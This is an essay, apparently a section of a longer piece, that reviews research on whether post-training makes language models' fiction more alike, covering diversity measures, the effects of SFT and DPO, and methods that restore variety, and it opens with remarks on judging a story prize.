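A confident judge can also talk the others round in discussion. Judges could guard against this by writing down their scores before they meet, as the Santa Barbara panel did, and the prize could publish how far those scores agreed. It could also publish a page on what the judges are looking for, which needn't be a marking scheme. Even a statement that the panel will prefer an ambitious story with faults to a neat one without any would give writers some guidance, and would give the first readers a reason to send an odd story through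 to the judges when they weren't sure about it.

The first readers' work is the easiest part to check. The Commonwealth prize could have a second person read one entry in 20, chosen at random. This would take about 390 extra readings and show how often two readers make the same decision. Because so few stories get through, the prize should also give new readers some longlisted entries, mixed in with rejected ones.

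Checking the panel's verdicts would require a second panel to judge the same 25 stories without knowing the first panel's choices. The 2026 shortlist had seven stories each from Africa and Asia, six from the Caribbean, three from Canada and Europe and two from the Pacific. If two panels each picked one winner from each region at random, they would agree on 1.3 of the five on average. If two real panels agreed on four, that would be good evidence that the verdicts don't depend much on who is judging that year. If they agreed on only two, the organisers might do better to split the money equally among all 25 writers.

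## Does post-training make model writing more alike?

People who say that AI stories are all alike often blame post-training, and some blame preference tuning in particular. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Finished assistants may write similar stories because their base models already had the same habits. Comparing an assistant with its base model gives better evidence about the cause, but the assistant has usually been through both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning. Separating their effects requires measurements at each stage.

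When a model's outputs become more alike, researchers call it diversity loss, or mode collapse if it is severe. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises two often-cited studies. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI help could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike, but they studied people writing with a model's help, so their result is little evidence about training. Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied training, though neither of their tasks was fiction writing. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's summaries less varied, both for one source text and across different texts, but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

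### Elias, Mara and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model five simple requests for fiction, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 per cent, "keeper" in 48.1, "Elias" in 26.5, "Mara" in 16.7 and "Elara" in 13.1. The other six were professions, such as clockmaker and librarian. Of Claude's stories, 56 per cent were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The character at her grandmother's window in the invented specimen of stock prose is also called Mara.

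The 88.3 per cent partly reflects how the researchers chose the words. They used a statistical test to pick out the most common ones, and some words will be more common than others in any large collection of stories. But human writers repeat their favourite words far less. In a collection of 2,700 recent novels, "lighthouse" occurs 5.5 times per million words, against about 3,000 in the machine stories. "Elias" is about 900 times as common in the machine stories as in the novels.

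A bare request is also an extreme test because the model has to supply everything. A person told only to "write a story" might fall back on a few stock settings too, and Hamilton and Mimno did not compare the models with people given the same request. They did check amateur stories from a Reddit forum, where the 11 words were about as rare as in the novels, but those writers were responding to more specific prompts. They say that models behave similarly with more complex requests, though their figures cover only the simple ones.

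Hamilton and Mimno were able to look for the source of "Elias" because OLMo 3's training data are public. The 11 words were rare in the web pages and books used for the base model. In the post-training data they found 78,958 stories, many of them fan fiction or adult material, but only about 3,000 contained any of the words.

| Training stage | Stories in the data | Stories with any of the 11 words |
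|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Li and colleagues cite this work as tracing the recurring names to preference data, which goes further than the evidence. The words are more concentrated in the data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), but the SFT data contain almost four times as many stories that use them. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred response in each DPO pair. DPO learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, so if lighthouses were equally common in both, the pairs would not particularly train the model to write about them. Counting the rejected stories would be an easy next step.

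Frequency alone can't explain the pattern. "Elara" is about 11 times as common in the machine stories as in the post-training stories, and "lighthouse" is about 300 times as common. The figures for the machine stories pool all four models, though only the OLMo model learned from these post-training stories. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content and so fall back on the few harmless stories that remain.

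Differences in what users asked for may explain some of this. Most of the training stories probably answered specific requests, such as one for a scene with characters from a cartoon. When a user makes a vague request, the relevant examples are the stories that answered other vague requests, and lighthouses may be much more common among those. The lighthouse stories were most common in generic fiction, which fits this explanation, but Hamilton and Mimno broke down their counts by stage and source, not by how specific the request was.

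### Habits of plot

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) gave models much more material to work from. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each of 10,272 human short stories from published anthologies into a writing prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every prompt. Including the human originals and excluding a few refusals, there were 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words. Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 questions about each story, on topics such as plot, character and the order of events. In a sample of 240 answers, it agreed well with people (a kappa of 0.84).

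These are some of the largest differences, as percentages of stories:

| Feature | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52 | 77 |
| No subplots | 57 | 79 |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 46 | 69 |
| Feelings appear as bodily sensations | 38 | 81 |
| Imagery of smell | 57 | 82 |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59 | 38 |

The human authors named an emotion outright in 29 per cent of stories and the models in only 8 per cent. When it comes to feelings, the models seem to follow the writing teacher's advice to "show, don't tell" more closely than published writers do. But the models also had the narrator explain the theme, which goes against that advice.

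A program given only the answers about narrative, not those about style, separated human from machine stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100 (macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights both groups equally). Editing the prose barely disguised the machine stories. When the researchers had Gemini remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults from 278 of its own stories, the score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9.

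But stories can be easy to identify as a group and still differ a lot from one another. Russell and colleagues also measured how spread out the stories were, treating each story's answers as a position in a space with many dimensions. Human stories lay 22 per cent further from their own average than a typical model's stories did from theirs. The gap is real, but perhaps smaller than the lighthouses would lead us to expect, given that many authors wrote the human stories and each model is in effect one author. However, some of the variety in the models' stories came from the 10,272 premises they were given, which people had invented.

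The study's most striking results come from methods that make the gap between human and machine stories look wider. Of the six stories written for each prompt, the human one was the rarest 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. The researchers measured rarity by the distance to a story's 25 nearest neighbours, but the collection has five machine stories for every human one, so a machine story would tend to have more close neighbours even if people and models were equally varied. Their chart shows the five models clustered together, well away from the human stories, but it uses a projection designed to separate groups.

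The models also had habits of their own. GPT-5.4 used gossip to move the plot in 64 per cent of its stories, against 44 to 55 per cent for the other sources. A program using only narrative features correctly identified which of six sources a story came from 68 per cent of the time. It mostly confused DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi with one another. "AI fiction" is therefore more varied than the complaint implies, though most of these models would still disappoint a reader who wanted more subplots. All five models are finished assistants, so the study can't show which part of training gave them these habits.

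### Counting different stories

To track how variety changes during training, researchers need a number they can calculate at every stage. They have to decide which texts to compare, such as several answers to one prompt or answers to many prompts. They also have to decide what kind of difference counts, because two stories about lonely lighthouse keepers may share hardly any phrases, while two with the same opening sentence may end completely differently.

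Karouzos and colleagues compared 16 answers to each prompt. For differences in meaning, a program turned every answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. The average distance between the 16 lists is one measure of variety. The Vendi score turns the same information into an effective number of different texts:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

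The values of λ are the eigenvalues of a table showing how similar each text is to every other, with each entry divided by the number of texts. If the 16 stories fall into groups, with identical stories within each group and nothing in common between groups, each λ is one group's share of the stories. Two groups of eight give a score of 2. Fifteen copies of one story and a single different one give about 1.26, because the different story adds little to what a user would normally see. Sixteen unrelated stories would score 16.

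The study followed 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 along three training routes. The "Think" route trains models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data came from two other language models. The "Instruct" route starts from the Think model after SFT and adds a second round of SFT on examples from a wider range of sources, then its own DPO and reinforcement learning. The "RL-Zero" route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

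Averaged over 15 tasks, from summaries to computer code, SFT removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety in meaning on the Think route, and DPO removed another 4. On the Instruct route, SFT removed 38 per cent and DPO another 23. So the same sequence of methods narrowed the two models at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data, since two teachers can supply only a limited number of ways of answering. That is plausible, but the Instruct model's unusual starting point makes it hard to be sure.

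The fiction experiment used 500 prompts from the WritingPrompts collection. The table shows the effective number of different stories out of 16, and how often an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred a story to the base model's.

| Stage | Think: effective stories | Think: wins | Instruct: effective stories | Instruct: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.9 | | 6.9 | |
| After SFT | 2.9 | 96.8% | 3.2 | 93.1% |
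| After DPO | 2.6 | 98.0% | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Final model | 2.6 | 97.3% | 2.6 | 97.3% |

On both routes, the average distance between stories fell by 63 per cent, and the final models' stories beat the base model's in over 97 per cent of comparisons. SFT accounts for 88 per cent of the fall in distance on the Think route and 78 per cent on the Instruct route. However, the second round of SFT on the Instruct route increased variety slightly, from 2.9 effective stories to 3.2, so a model can evidently become more varied during SFT if the examples are broad enough.

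The win rate is less impressive than it sounds because a base model often drifts away from the request, which makes it easy to beat. Drift also counts as variety. If one of the base model's 16 answers turned into a forum argument, the Vendi score would rise, but the user wouldn't get another story. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated good variety from bad by measuring only the correct answers. No such filter exists for fiction, but a reader could at least discard the answers that aren't stories and measure the variety again.

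The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the base model's variety, with 6.7 to 7.0 effective stories, so post-training doesn't have to make a model's fiction less varied. But the rewards in this training had nothing to do with stories, and the models' stories were hardly better than the base model's, winning 49 to 55 per cent of the time.

A count of distinct words and phrases, adjusted for length, gives the opposite result for the same stories, rising from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model. The final models used more varied wording but wrote a smaller range of stories, so measuring only vocabulary would wrongly suggest that post-training had made the stories far more varied.

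Other model families also lose diversity during post-training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on stories beginning "Once upon a time", measuring how widely attributes such as location varied from story to story. The tuned versions' stories were substantially less varied however the models were prompted, including when they were asked for several stories at once. Larger tuned models generally produced less variety than smaller ones, so scale alone seems unlikely to fix the problem.

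### One model at four stages

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues studied how a story progresses as well as how stories differ. They took the openings of 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 by writers recruited for guided workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a free self-publishing site. Four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model (base, SFT, DPO and final) each wrote five continuations of every opening, and the researchers compared these with the human author's text.

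Their measure of topic movement needs some explaining. A program turns each sentence into an embedding and measures the jump in meaning from one sentence to the next. The researchers then divide the standard deviation of these jumps by their average. A story that stays with one subject for several sentences and then leaps to another scores high, while one that moves on by the same amount every time scores low, whether its steps are large or small. For emotion, another program labelled each sentence, and for style they compared embeddings designed to ignore content. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

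| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic movement | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Variety of style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

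The final model's topic movement is 22 per cent less uneven than the human authors', although its average jump is slightly larger. When the researchers shuffled the sentences of the human continuations, unevenness fell by 0.023, to about the level of the final model's stories in their original order. Human writers evidently arrange their sentences to stay on a subject for a while and then leave it abruptly, and the model does this much less.

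In the base model's continuations, 79 per cent of sentences showed conflict, surprise or curiosity, against 41 per cent in the human ones, so some reduction was an improvement. SFT lowered the figure to 37 per cent, much as an editor might tone down an overwrought draft. But DPO lowered it further to 22 per cent, well below the human level. Sadness and warmth held steady after SFT, so the later stages mostly removed conflict and curiosity, which most plots need.

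The final model's style also varied less with the kind of story it was continuing, even though its instructions told it to keep the same style and voice. On a scale where 0 means that two sets of stories have the same mix of styles, the human collections were up to 0.61 apart, while the final model's continuations of them were at most 0.01 apart. Stories from *The New Yorker* lost the most of their original style, because they were furthest from the model's usual style to begin with. For the workshop stories, every stage of post-training brought the model's style closer to the human one, so a developer who tested only on those stories would think the training had worked.

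Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether they found the later continuations flatter, so we don't know whether readers would notice the drop from 0.104 to 0.081 in the unevenness of topic movement. They also used a high temperature, 1.2, which may have made the base model's writing more erratic than usual. Its continuations of *The New Yorker* averaged 12 sentences in about 500 words, which suggests many were barely punctuated. When the researchers compared equal numbers of sentences, the base model's variety of style fell from 6.03 times the human level to 2.50, and the SFT model's from 0.84 to 0.44.

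### How much of this is preference tuning?

The best evidence that preference tuning narrows style comes from comparing the five continuations that each version of the model wrote for a single opening, which avoids comparing one model with hundreds of authors. Most of the narrowing in this model happened during DPO. With the base model's variety of style set to 1, variety was 0.83 after SFT, 0.37 after DPO and 0.43 in the final model. The SFT and DPO versions received the same instructions and wrote at similar length, so neither factor can explain the drop between them.

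The contrast was even sharper for the StoryStar openings. In one of the study's checks, variety of style between stories rose to 1.45 times the human level after SFT, then fell to 0.31 times that level after DPO.

By contrast, SFT caused most of the narrowing in the Olmo 3 study's stories. The two studies used related models but differed in model size, temperature and task. One measured the content of whole stories, while the other measured their style. SFT may mostly determine what a model writes about, and DPO how it writes. Applying both measures to the same stories would test this.

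Even within *Narrative Flattening*, the result depends on the stories. When the model continued the workshop stories, the unevenness of its topic movement fell from 0.098 to 0.080 at SFT and didn't fall further. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also found mixed results when it measured OLMo-2 models on a story-writing task after SFT and after DPO. Which stage narrowed the model's choices more depended on the training recipe and model size.

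The same work compared two methods of preference tuning by their branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens effectively available to a model at each step. The branching factor was 2.35 after SFT, 2.17 after DPO, and 2.19 after PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. Because the choices multiply, the drop from 2.35 to 2.17 would cut the effective number of possible continuations by a factor of about 2,900 over 100 tokens. DPO and PPO had almost the same effect, so replacing one with the other may make little difference.

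Some of the sameness comes from the prompts rather than from training. The base model in *Narrative Flattening* received only the opening of a story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it. When Li and colleagues added that instruction to the base model's prompt, its variety of style on *The New Yorker* fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70. The final model scored 0.37 in this check, so the instruction alone produced nearly 90 per cent of the apparent drop between the two models. It had no such effect on the other two collections and hardly changed topic movement, so it can't explain the whole pattern. Still, any study that gives a base model and an assistant different prompts is partly measuring the effect of the prompts.

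Base models can also fall short of human variety before post-training begins. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the OLMo base model already had more than a third of the final gap in topic movement. On the same stories, the base versions of Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-12B had less than half the human variety of style. Post-training then cut Gemma's from 0.47 to 0.09, a much worse loss, but undoing it completely would still leave the model with less than half the range of the magazine's writers. One model may never match the variety of hundreds of writers working over 74 years, and it isn't obvious that it should.

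SFT can narrow a model's output even without preference tuning. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side in questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning all made that side dominate the models' ordinary answers and made the models worse at arguing the other side on request. The training data were deliberately one-sided and had nothing to do with fiction, so the study shows only that SFT can have this effect. If the same thing happens with stories, users who want something other than a model's usual story may not be able to get it by asking.

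Training can also leave a model too varied. Skobelev and colleagues measured the chance that two answers to one question would match, or the average similarity between them, and divided it by the same figure for people. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too alike, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied. Four small instruction-tuned models had ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 on programming problems, so at least one wrote more varied programs than human programmers did. This comparison somewhat overstates the models' variety, because the human programs all worked while the models' programs didn't have to, and mistakes add variety. But further supervised fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratio towards 1, whether it had started above or below. The researchers also prove that the ratio must approach 1 as a model gets better at predicting the human answers.

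The result is for programs, and nobody has shown that the same repair works for fiction. Still, it makes it hard to argue that SFT inherently reduces variety. SFT moves a model towards the variety of its training examples, and a model trained on examples from two other assistants has little variety to learn.

The strongest claim is that preference tuning is what makes model writing alike. It is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it may be right about style in some models. The difference matters to a developer deciding what to change. Undoing the effect of DPO would recover about 0.3 of the 4.3 effective stories lost in the Olmo 3 study's Think model, but most of the lost variety in style in the OLMo model that continued stories from *The New Yorker*.

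## Why preference tuning narrows writing, and what widens it

In the OLMo model that Li and colleagues followed, DPO removed more than half of the stylistic variety left after SFT. No rater had asked for this, nor could a rater who sees only one pair of texts at a time. A few lines of algebra show how a mild preference among raters can become a near-total one in the model.

### How 60 per cent becomes 98 per cent

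Preference tuning tries to raise the reward that a model earns while keeping the model close to how it was before. A number called β (beta) sets the price of moving away. When β is small, the model can move a long way for a small gain in reward. If training finds the best possible compromise, then for every text

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The term exp(x) means e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that without a penalty for moving away, a model could do no better than to write its highest-scoring text every time.

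The rewards come from raters' choices, usually through the same formula that turns examiners' comparisons into a ranking. If a share p of raters prefer text A to text B, the formula sets the two rewards so that

exp(reward of A − reward of B) = p / (1 − p)

Dividing the new probability of A by the new probability of B gives the new odds, and the scaling cancels out:

new odds of A = old odds of A × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

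Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer a story in which two sisters reconcile (A) to one in which they don't (B), and that before tuning the model was equally likely to write either. The old odds are 1, and p / (1 − p) is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. With β at 0.1, the exponent 1/β is 10, and 1.5 to the power 10 is about 57.7, so the new odds of A over B are about 57.7 to 1. The tuned model will write A about 98 per cent of the time and B, which 40 of the 100 raters preferred, about once in 59 stories.

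Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. In their Proposition 3.1, the tuned probability is proportional to the starting probability times p^(1/β), which gives the same odds. The result holds for both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the example of the sisters shows one of the milder effects in that range. The table gives the share of outputs that would be A if the model was equally likely to write either text at the start.

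| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In the invented example, 60 readers want a story fully resolved and 40 want nothing resolved. By the same arithmetic, if a model started out equally likely to write resolved, half-resolved and unresolved stories, tuning it with a reward model fitted to those readers' choices and a β of 0.1 would make about 93 per cent of its stories resolved, 6 per cent half-resolved and 0.4 per cent unresolved.

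Setting β to 1 would reproduce the raters' shares exactly, but it would also keep the model's mistakes. Suppose only 5 per cent of raters prefer a story with muddled pronouns to a clean version. At β = 1 the muddled story would still make up 5 per cent of the output, and at 0.1 it would practically vanish. A low β removes minority taste along with bad writing, because the formula contains only the share of raters who prefer each version, not their reasons. In the data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and much of that was probably noise. Exaggerating the majority preference is useful when the disagreement is noise, much as a vote is more reliable than one voter, but it does harm when the minority consists of careful readers who want a different ending.

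The formula describes the end point of ideal training, and real training can stop well short of it. It also doesn't cover SFT, which caused most of the narrowing in the Olmo 3 study's stories. The formula's result still depends heavily on the old probabilities. For example, an opening that the model used 1 per cent of the time, and that 60 per cent of raters preferred to the usual one, would rise to about 37 per cent at β = 0.1. Preference tuning could in principle make a model's writing stranger if raters liked strange writing.

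### Popular outputs get more practice

The old probabilities also matter during training. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own samples, so the endings it writes most often get more chances to earn a reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that, under idealised conditions, the push towards each outcome is multiplied by how often the model already produces it. If two endings are equally good and both beat a third, the more common of the two gains probability faster, which increases its advantage as training continues.

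Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but that is true only when training aims solely at reward. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model lets the tuned model still produce the rarer ending sometimes. If every ending earned exactly the same reward, training would not change their probabilities either, because none would do better than average.

Their correction divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in a batch of samples. On a toy grid with several equally good squares, standard training settled on one and the corrected version covered them all. They also tested it on reasoning problems and molecules, but not on fiction. Two samples can be the same molecule, but two stories hardly ever match word for word. Unless somebody first decided which stories count as the same, every story in a batch would have the same frequency and the correction would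 do nothing.

### A liking for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the raters' choices as well as the algorithm. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have met before and can take in easily. If raters do this with text, the reward includes a bonus for being typical. The old probability is a convenient measure of how typical a text is, so

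reward = quality + f × log(old probability)

where log undoes exp and f is the strength of the liking. Putting this reward into the first formula turns the bonus into extra copies of the old probability:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + f/β) × exp(quality / β)

Any f above zero makes the power greater than one. With f at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the power is 3. If the model used one of two equally good openings 75 per cent of the time before tuning and the other 25 per cent, their odds go from 3 to 1 to 27 to 1, and the more common opening takes 96 per cent. Competent stories are often nearly equal in quality, and tuning then consistently favours the more familiar one.

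*Verbalized Sampling* takes evidence from HelpSteer, a collection of assistant responses that people rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each response was by its probability under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. For each standard deviation by which one response was more typical than the other, the odds that raters had found it more helpful rose by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model.

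This bias is modest, but training would also raise it to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, a factor of 1.42 becomes about 33.

In a second check, five smaller base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs from four preference datasets. One of those datasets records GPT-4's choices rather than people's, so LLM judges may share the bias.

All this is good evidence that raters favour predictable answers, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. If two responses are equally correct but one is clear and the other rambles, the clear one is probably both more predictable and more helpful. HelpSteer also consists of ordinary assistant answers, where a typical layout is often a real advantage. A direct test for fiction would have readers choose between stories that other readers had already judged equally good. Still, many of the general readers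 who compared imitations of famous authors said they chose the excerpt that "flows well", as this account predicts.

### Separating two jobs in the penalty

The price for moving away from the old model does two jobs. It discourages texts that were improbable before, and it encourages the model to spread its probability over many texts. In ordinary preference tuning β controls both. Slocum and colleagues give the spreading a control of its own, α (alpha), and call the method Soft Preference Learning. The result for two texts becomes

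new probability ∝ (old probability)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

When α equals β, this is ordinary preference tuning. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the preference of the 60 per cent majority accounts for 88 per cent of the output, compared with 98 per cent under ordinary tuning. When α is 1, it accounts for exactly 60 per cent.

The drawback comes from the first term. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, training raises the old probabilities to the power 0.1. A garbled sentence that was a million times less likely than a clear one is then only about four times less likely, unless the rewards widen the gap. Slocum and colleagues got their best results with α somewhere between β and 1, and quality fell when they raised α further.

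They tested the method on Mistral-7B, a small model, and one of their examples is a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. After ordinary DPO, the doctor was usually called Amelia and often looked after her father. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed the name but also produced non-words such as "felded". With α at twice β, the doctors included an Alanna with a sick mother and an Emma Hughes with an unconscious sister. The Emma Hughes story is a bit of a mess, though, because a person called Brenden "flickered in her thoughts" without explanation.

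Slocum and colleagues plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. Their method beat ordinary temperature changes on all nine combinations and beat every other sampling method on six. The measures came from general chat, one quality test was mostly about programming and business, and no readers compared the stories.

### Giving unusual stories more weight

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) trained models on stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, where many people answer the same prompt and readers vote on the results. The votes gave them pairs of better and worse stories to use in DPO. They weighted each pair by how much the winning story differed from the others written for its prompt, in content, style or both. The most ordinary story for a prompt got a weight of zero, so the pairs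 it won had no effect on training.

One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o wrote four stories about someone newly in charge who doubts himself, three about royals and one about a manager. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the new training wrote about a president who can't bring himself to kill, a child whose family hunts sea spirits, a bear prince facing an arranged marriage, and a couple sheltering from a storm. The bear prince story fits the prompt, but the storm story, judging by its one-line summary, may simply leave out the king.

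According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, Midjourney's method raised diversity by 23 per cent and lowered the quality score by 5 per cent. The 5 per cent drop is hard to interpret because the reward model that produced the score, which was trained on Reddit votes, also scored GPT-4o's stories above the human ones in the same collection.

People also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them:

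| New training against | Best story is in its set | Best story is in the other set | Its set is more diverse | Other set is more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| The same model with ordinary DPO | 50% | 34% | 62% | 26% |

The comparison with GPT-4o is more impressive, but it mixes the effect of the weights with the effect of training on Reddit stories. Even with ordinary DPO, the models trained on those stories were more varied than GPT-4o, probably because people had written the stories. The second row isolates the weights, but the difference in quality there could be chance, and the raters' agreement about diversity was only 0.12 on a scale like kappa's. The raters were five of the paper's authors, and they read summaries, which can't show style. The weights probably help, but these ratings are weak evidence that they do.

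The method needs many stories for each prompt. When each prompt had at most four, too many pairs had a weight near zero and quality fell. Setting a minimum weight or using better winning stories restored quality but reduced diversity somewhat.

Lanchantin and colleagues select preference pairs instead of weighting them as Chung and colleagues do. For each prompt, a model writes a pool of responses and a reward model scores them. Suppose the scores run from 2 to 10 and the developers set the margin at a quarter of that range, or 2 points. The method picks the rarest response that scores 8 or more as the preferred one, and the most common response that scores 4 or less as the rejected one. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on these pairs. The model learns to avoid being bad and common, whereas it would usually learn only to avoid being bad.

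The reported gains in diversity are 45.6 per cent for invented characters and 74.6 per cent for stories, with quality about the same as for standard methods. The "stories" were lists of five keywords for a story with a given title, and each character was a first name, a city and a job. The 45.6 per cent is the largest gain over a version of DPO that had itself made the model less varied. The gain over the original Llama model, which had named more than a tenth of its characters Astrid, was at most 30 per cent. When Chung and colleagues tried the method on whole stories, the results were usually a little more varied than those from ordinary DPO and less varied than those from their own method, though they sometimes scored slightly higher for quality.

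A newer method rewards a group of stories for differing from one another. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026), a model writes several stories for one prompt, and an LLM judge labels each story's genre, style and tone and lists its names. A story gets a higher reward if the group is evenly spread over the categories and if few of the other stories share its names. If all eight stories in a group used the name Elias, that name would add nothing to their rewards. Only stories that pass a basic quality test get these rewards, so a model can't be rewarded for varied nonsense.

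Across two small models, diversity scores averaged more than 9 per cent higher than with other methods, while quality held steady. This gain is smaller than the others, but it was measured on actual stories and against strong competing methods. Insisting on an even spread across the nine genres is odd, however, since a prompt about a grandmother's funeral probably doesn't need a ninth of its stories to be science fiction.

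### Asking for several answers at once

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for five responses and their probabilities in a single prompt. If someone asks an assistant five separate times for a joke about coffee, the most likely reply each time is the same joke, in which the coffee gets mugged. If they ask for five jokes at once, the most likely reply is a list of five different jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that also asking for probabilities brings the list closer to the range of responses the base model learned.

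They tried this on models of 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. A program scored diversity out of 100, and people rated how different pairs of outputs were from 1 to 4:

| | One at a time | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, program | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems, people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, program | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
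| Stories, people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, program | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. For stories, the program measured more than half of the gain from the list alone, but people noticed no real difference until the prompt also asked for probabilities. It isn't clear why asking for probabilities should matter so much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it mostly didn't on questions with many acceptable answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it scored 92.8 per cent for coverage when simply asked for all of them and 87.2 per cent when also asked for probabilities, while a small Llama model did very slightly better with probabilities. Those questions weren't creative writing, so both results can be right.

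The prompt uses more computing than asking for a single reply, and somebody has to read all five stories. An LLM judge also gave lower marks to work from lists, especially from smaller models, though larger models made up the loss when the prompt had them reason first. The larger models gained one and a half to two times as much diversity as the smaller ones. If that pattern holds, the prompt should work better on current models than on those in the table, but it can only bring out variety that post-training has left in the model.

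### More human writing

Further supervised fine-tuning on human text would restore variety in the model itself. Skobelev and colleagues tried this with answers to three large social surveys and with computer programs. Before the extra training, three of their four small models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents. After training on enough human answers, all four came close to the human rate. But a survey answer is a choice from a short list, and a model can learn how often people choose each option far more easily than it can learn all the ways to end a story.

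The closest test on fiction comes from Chung and colleagues, who first trained base models on the Reddit stories with SFT alone. These models were more varied than GPT-4o and the other assistants but less varied than the Reddit writers, and they had the lowest quality scores of all. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also start by training a base model on human fiction, about 18 million tokens from Project Gutenberg and a collection of online novels. They then add back part of the difference between the original assistant and the original base model so that the new model can follow instructions again. The amount they add is a compromise, because adding more also restores more of the assistant's habits.

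The kind of variety a model can learn depends on which human text it is trained on. Fine-tuning on one author's books made models much better at imitating that author, but a thousand stories in one novelist's style would be alike in a new way. Any later preference tuning will also apply its power of 1/β to the variety the human text supplied.

### Which differences are worth keeping

All the training methods need someone to decide what counts as different, and so far engineers have mostly chosen what is easy to measure. A lighthouse story doesn't change much if Elias becomes Tobias and the lighthouse becomes a space station. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* looked at two less superficial features of creative writing, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Variety in both still collapsed in a model whose training was meant to preserve diversity.

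Critics could help because they have names for differences of this kind. Developers could reward a group of stories about a betrayal for varying in Genette's terms, so that one begins after the betrayal and works backwards, another gives it a full scene and a third leaves it for the reader to infer. No published work appears to have tried this. Labelling such features is harder than labelling genre, and a model could learn to reorder scenes for no narrative reason.

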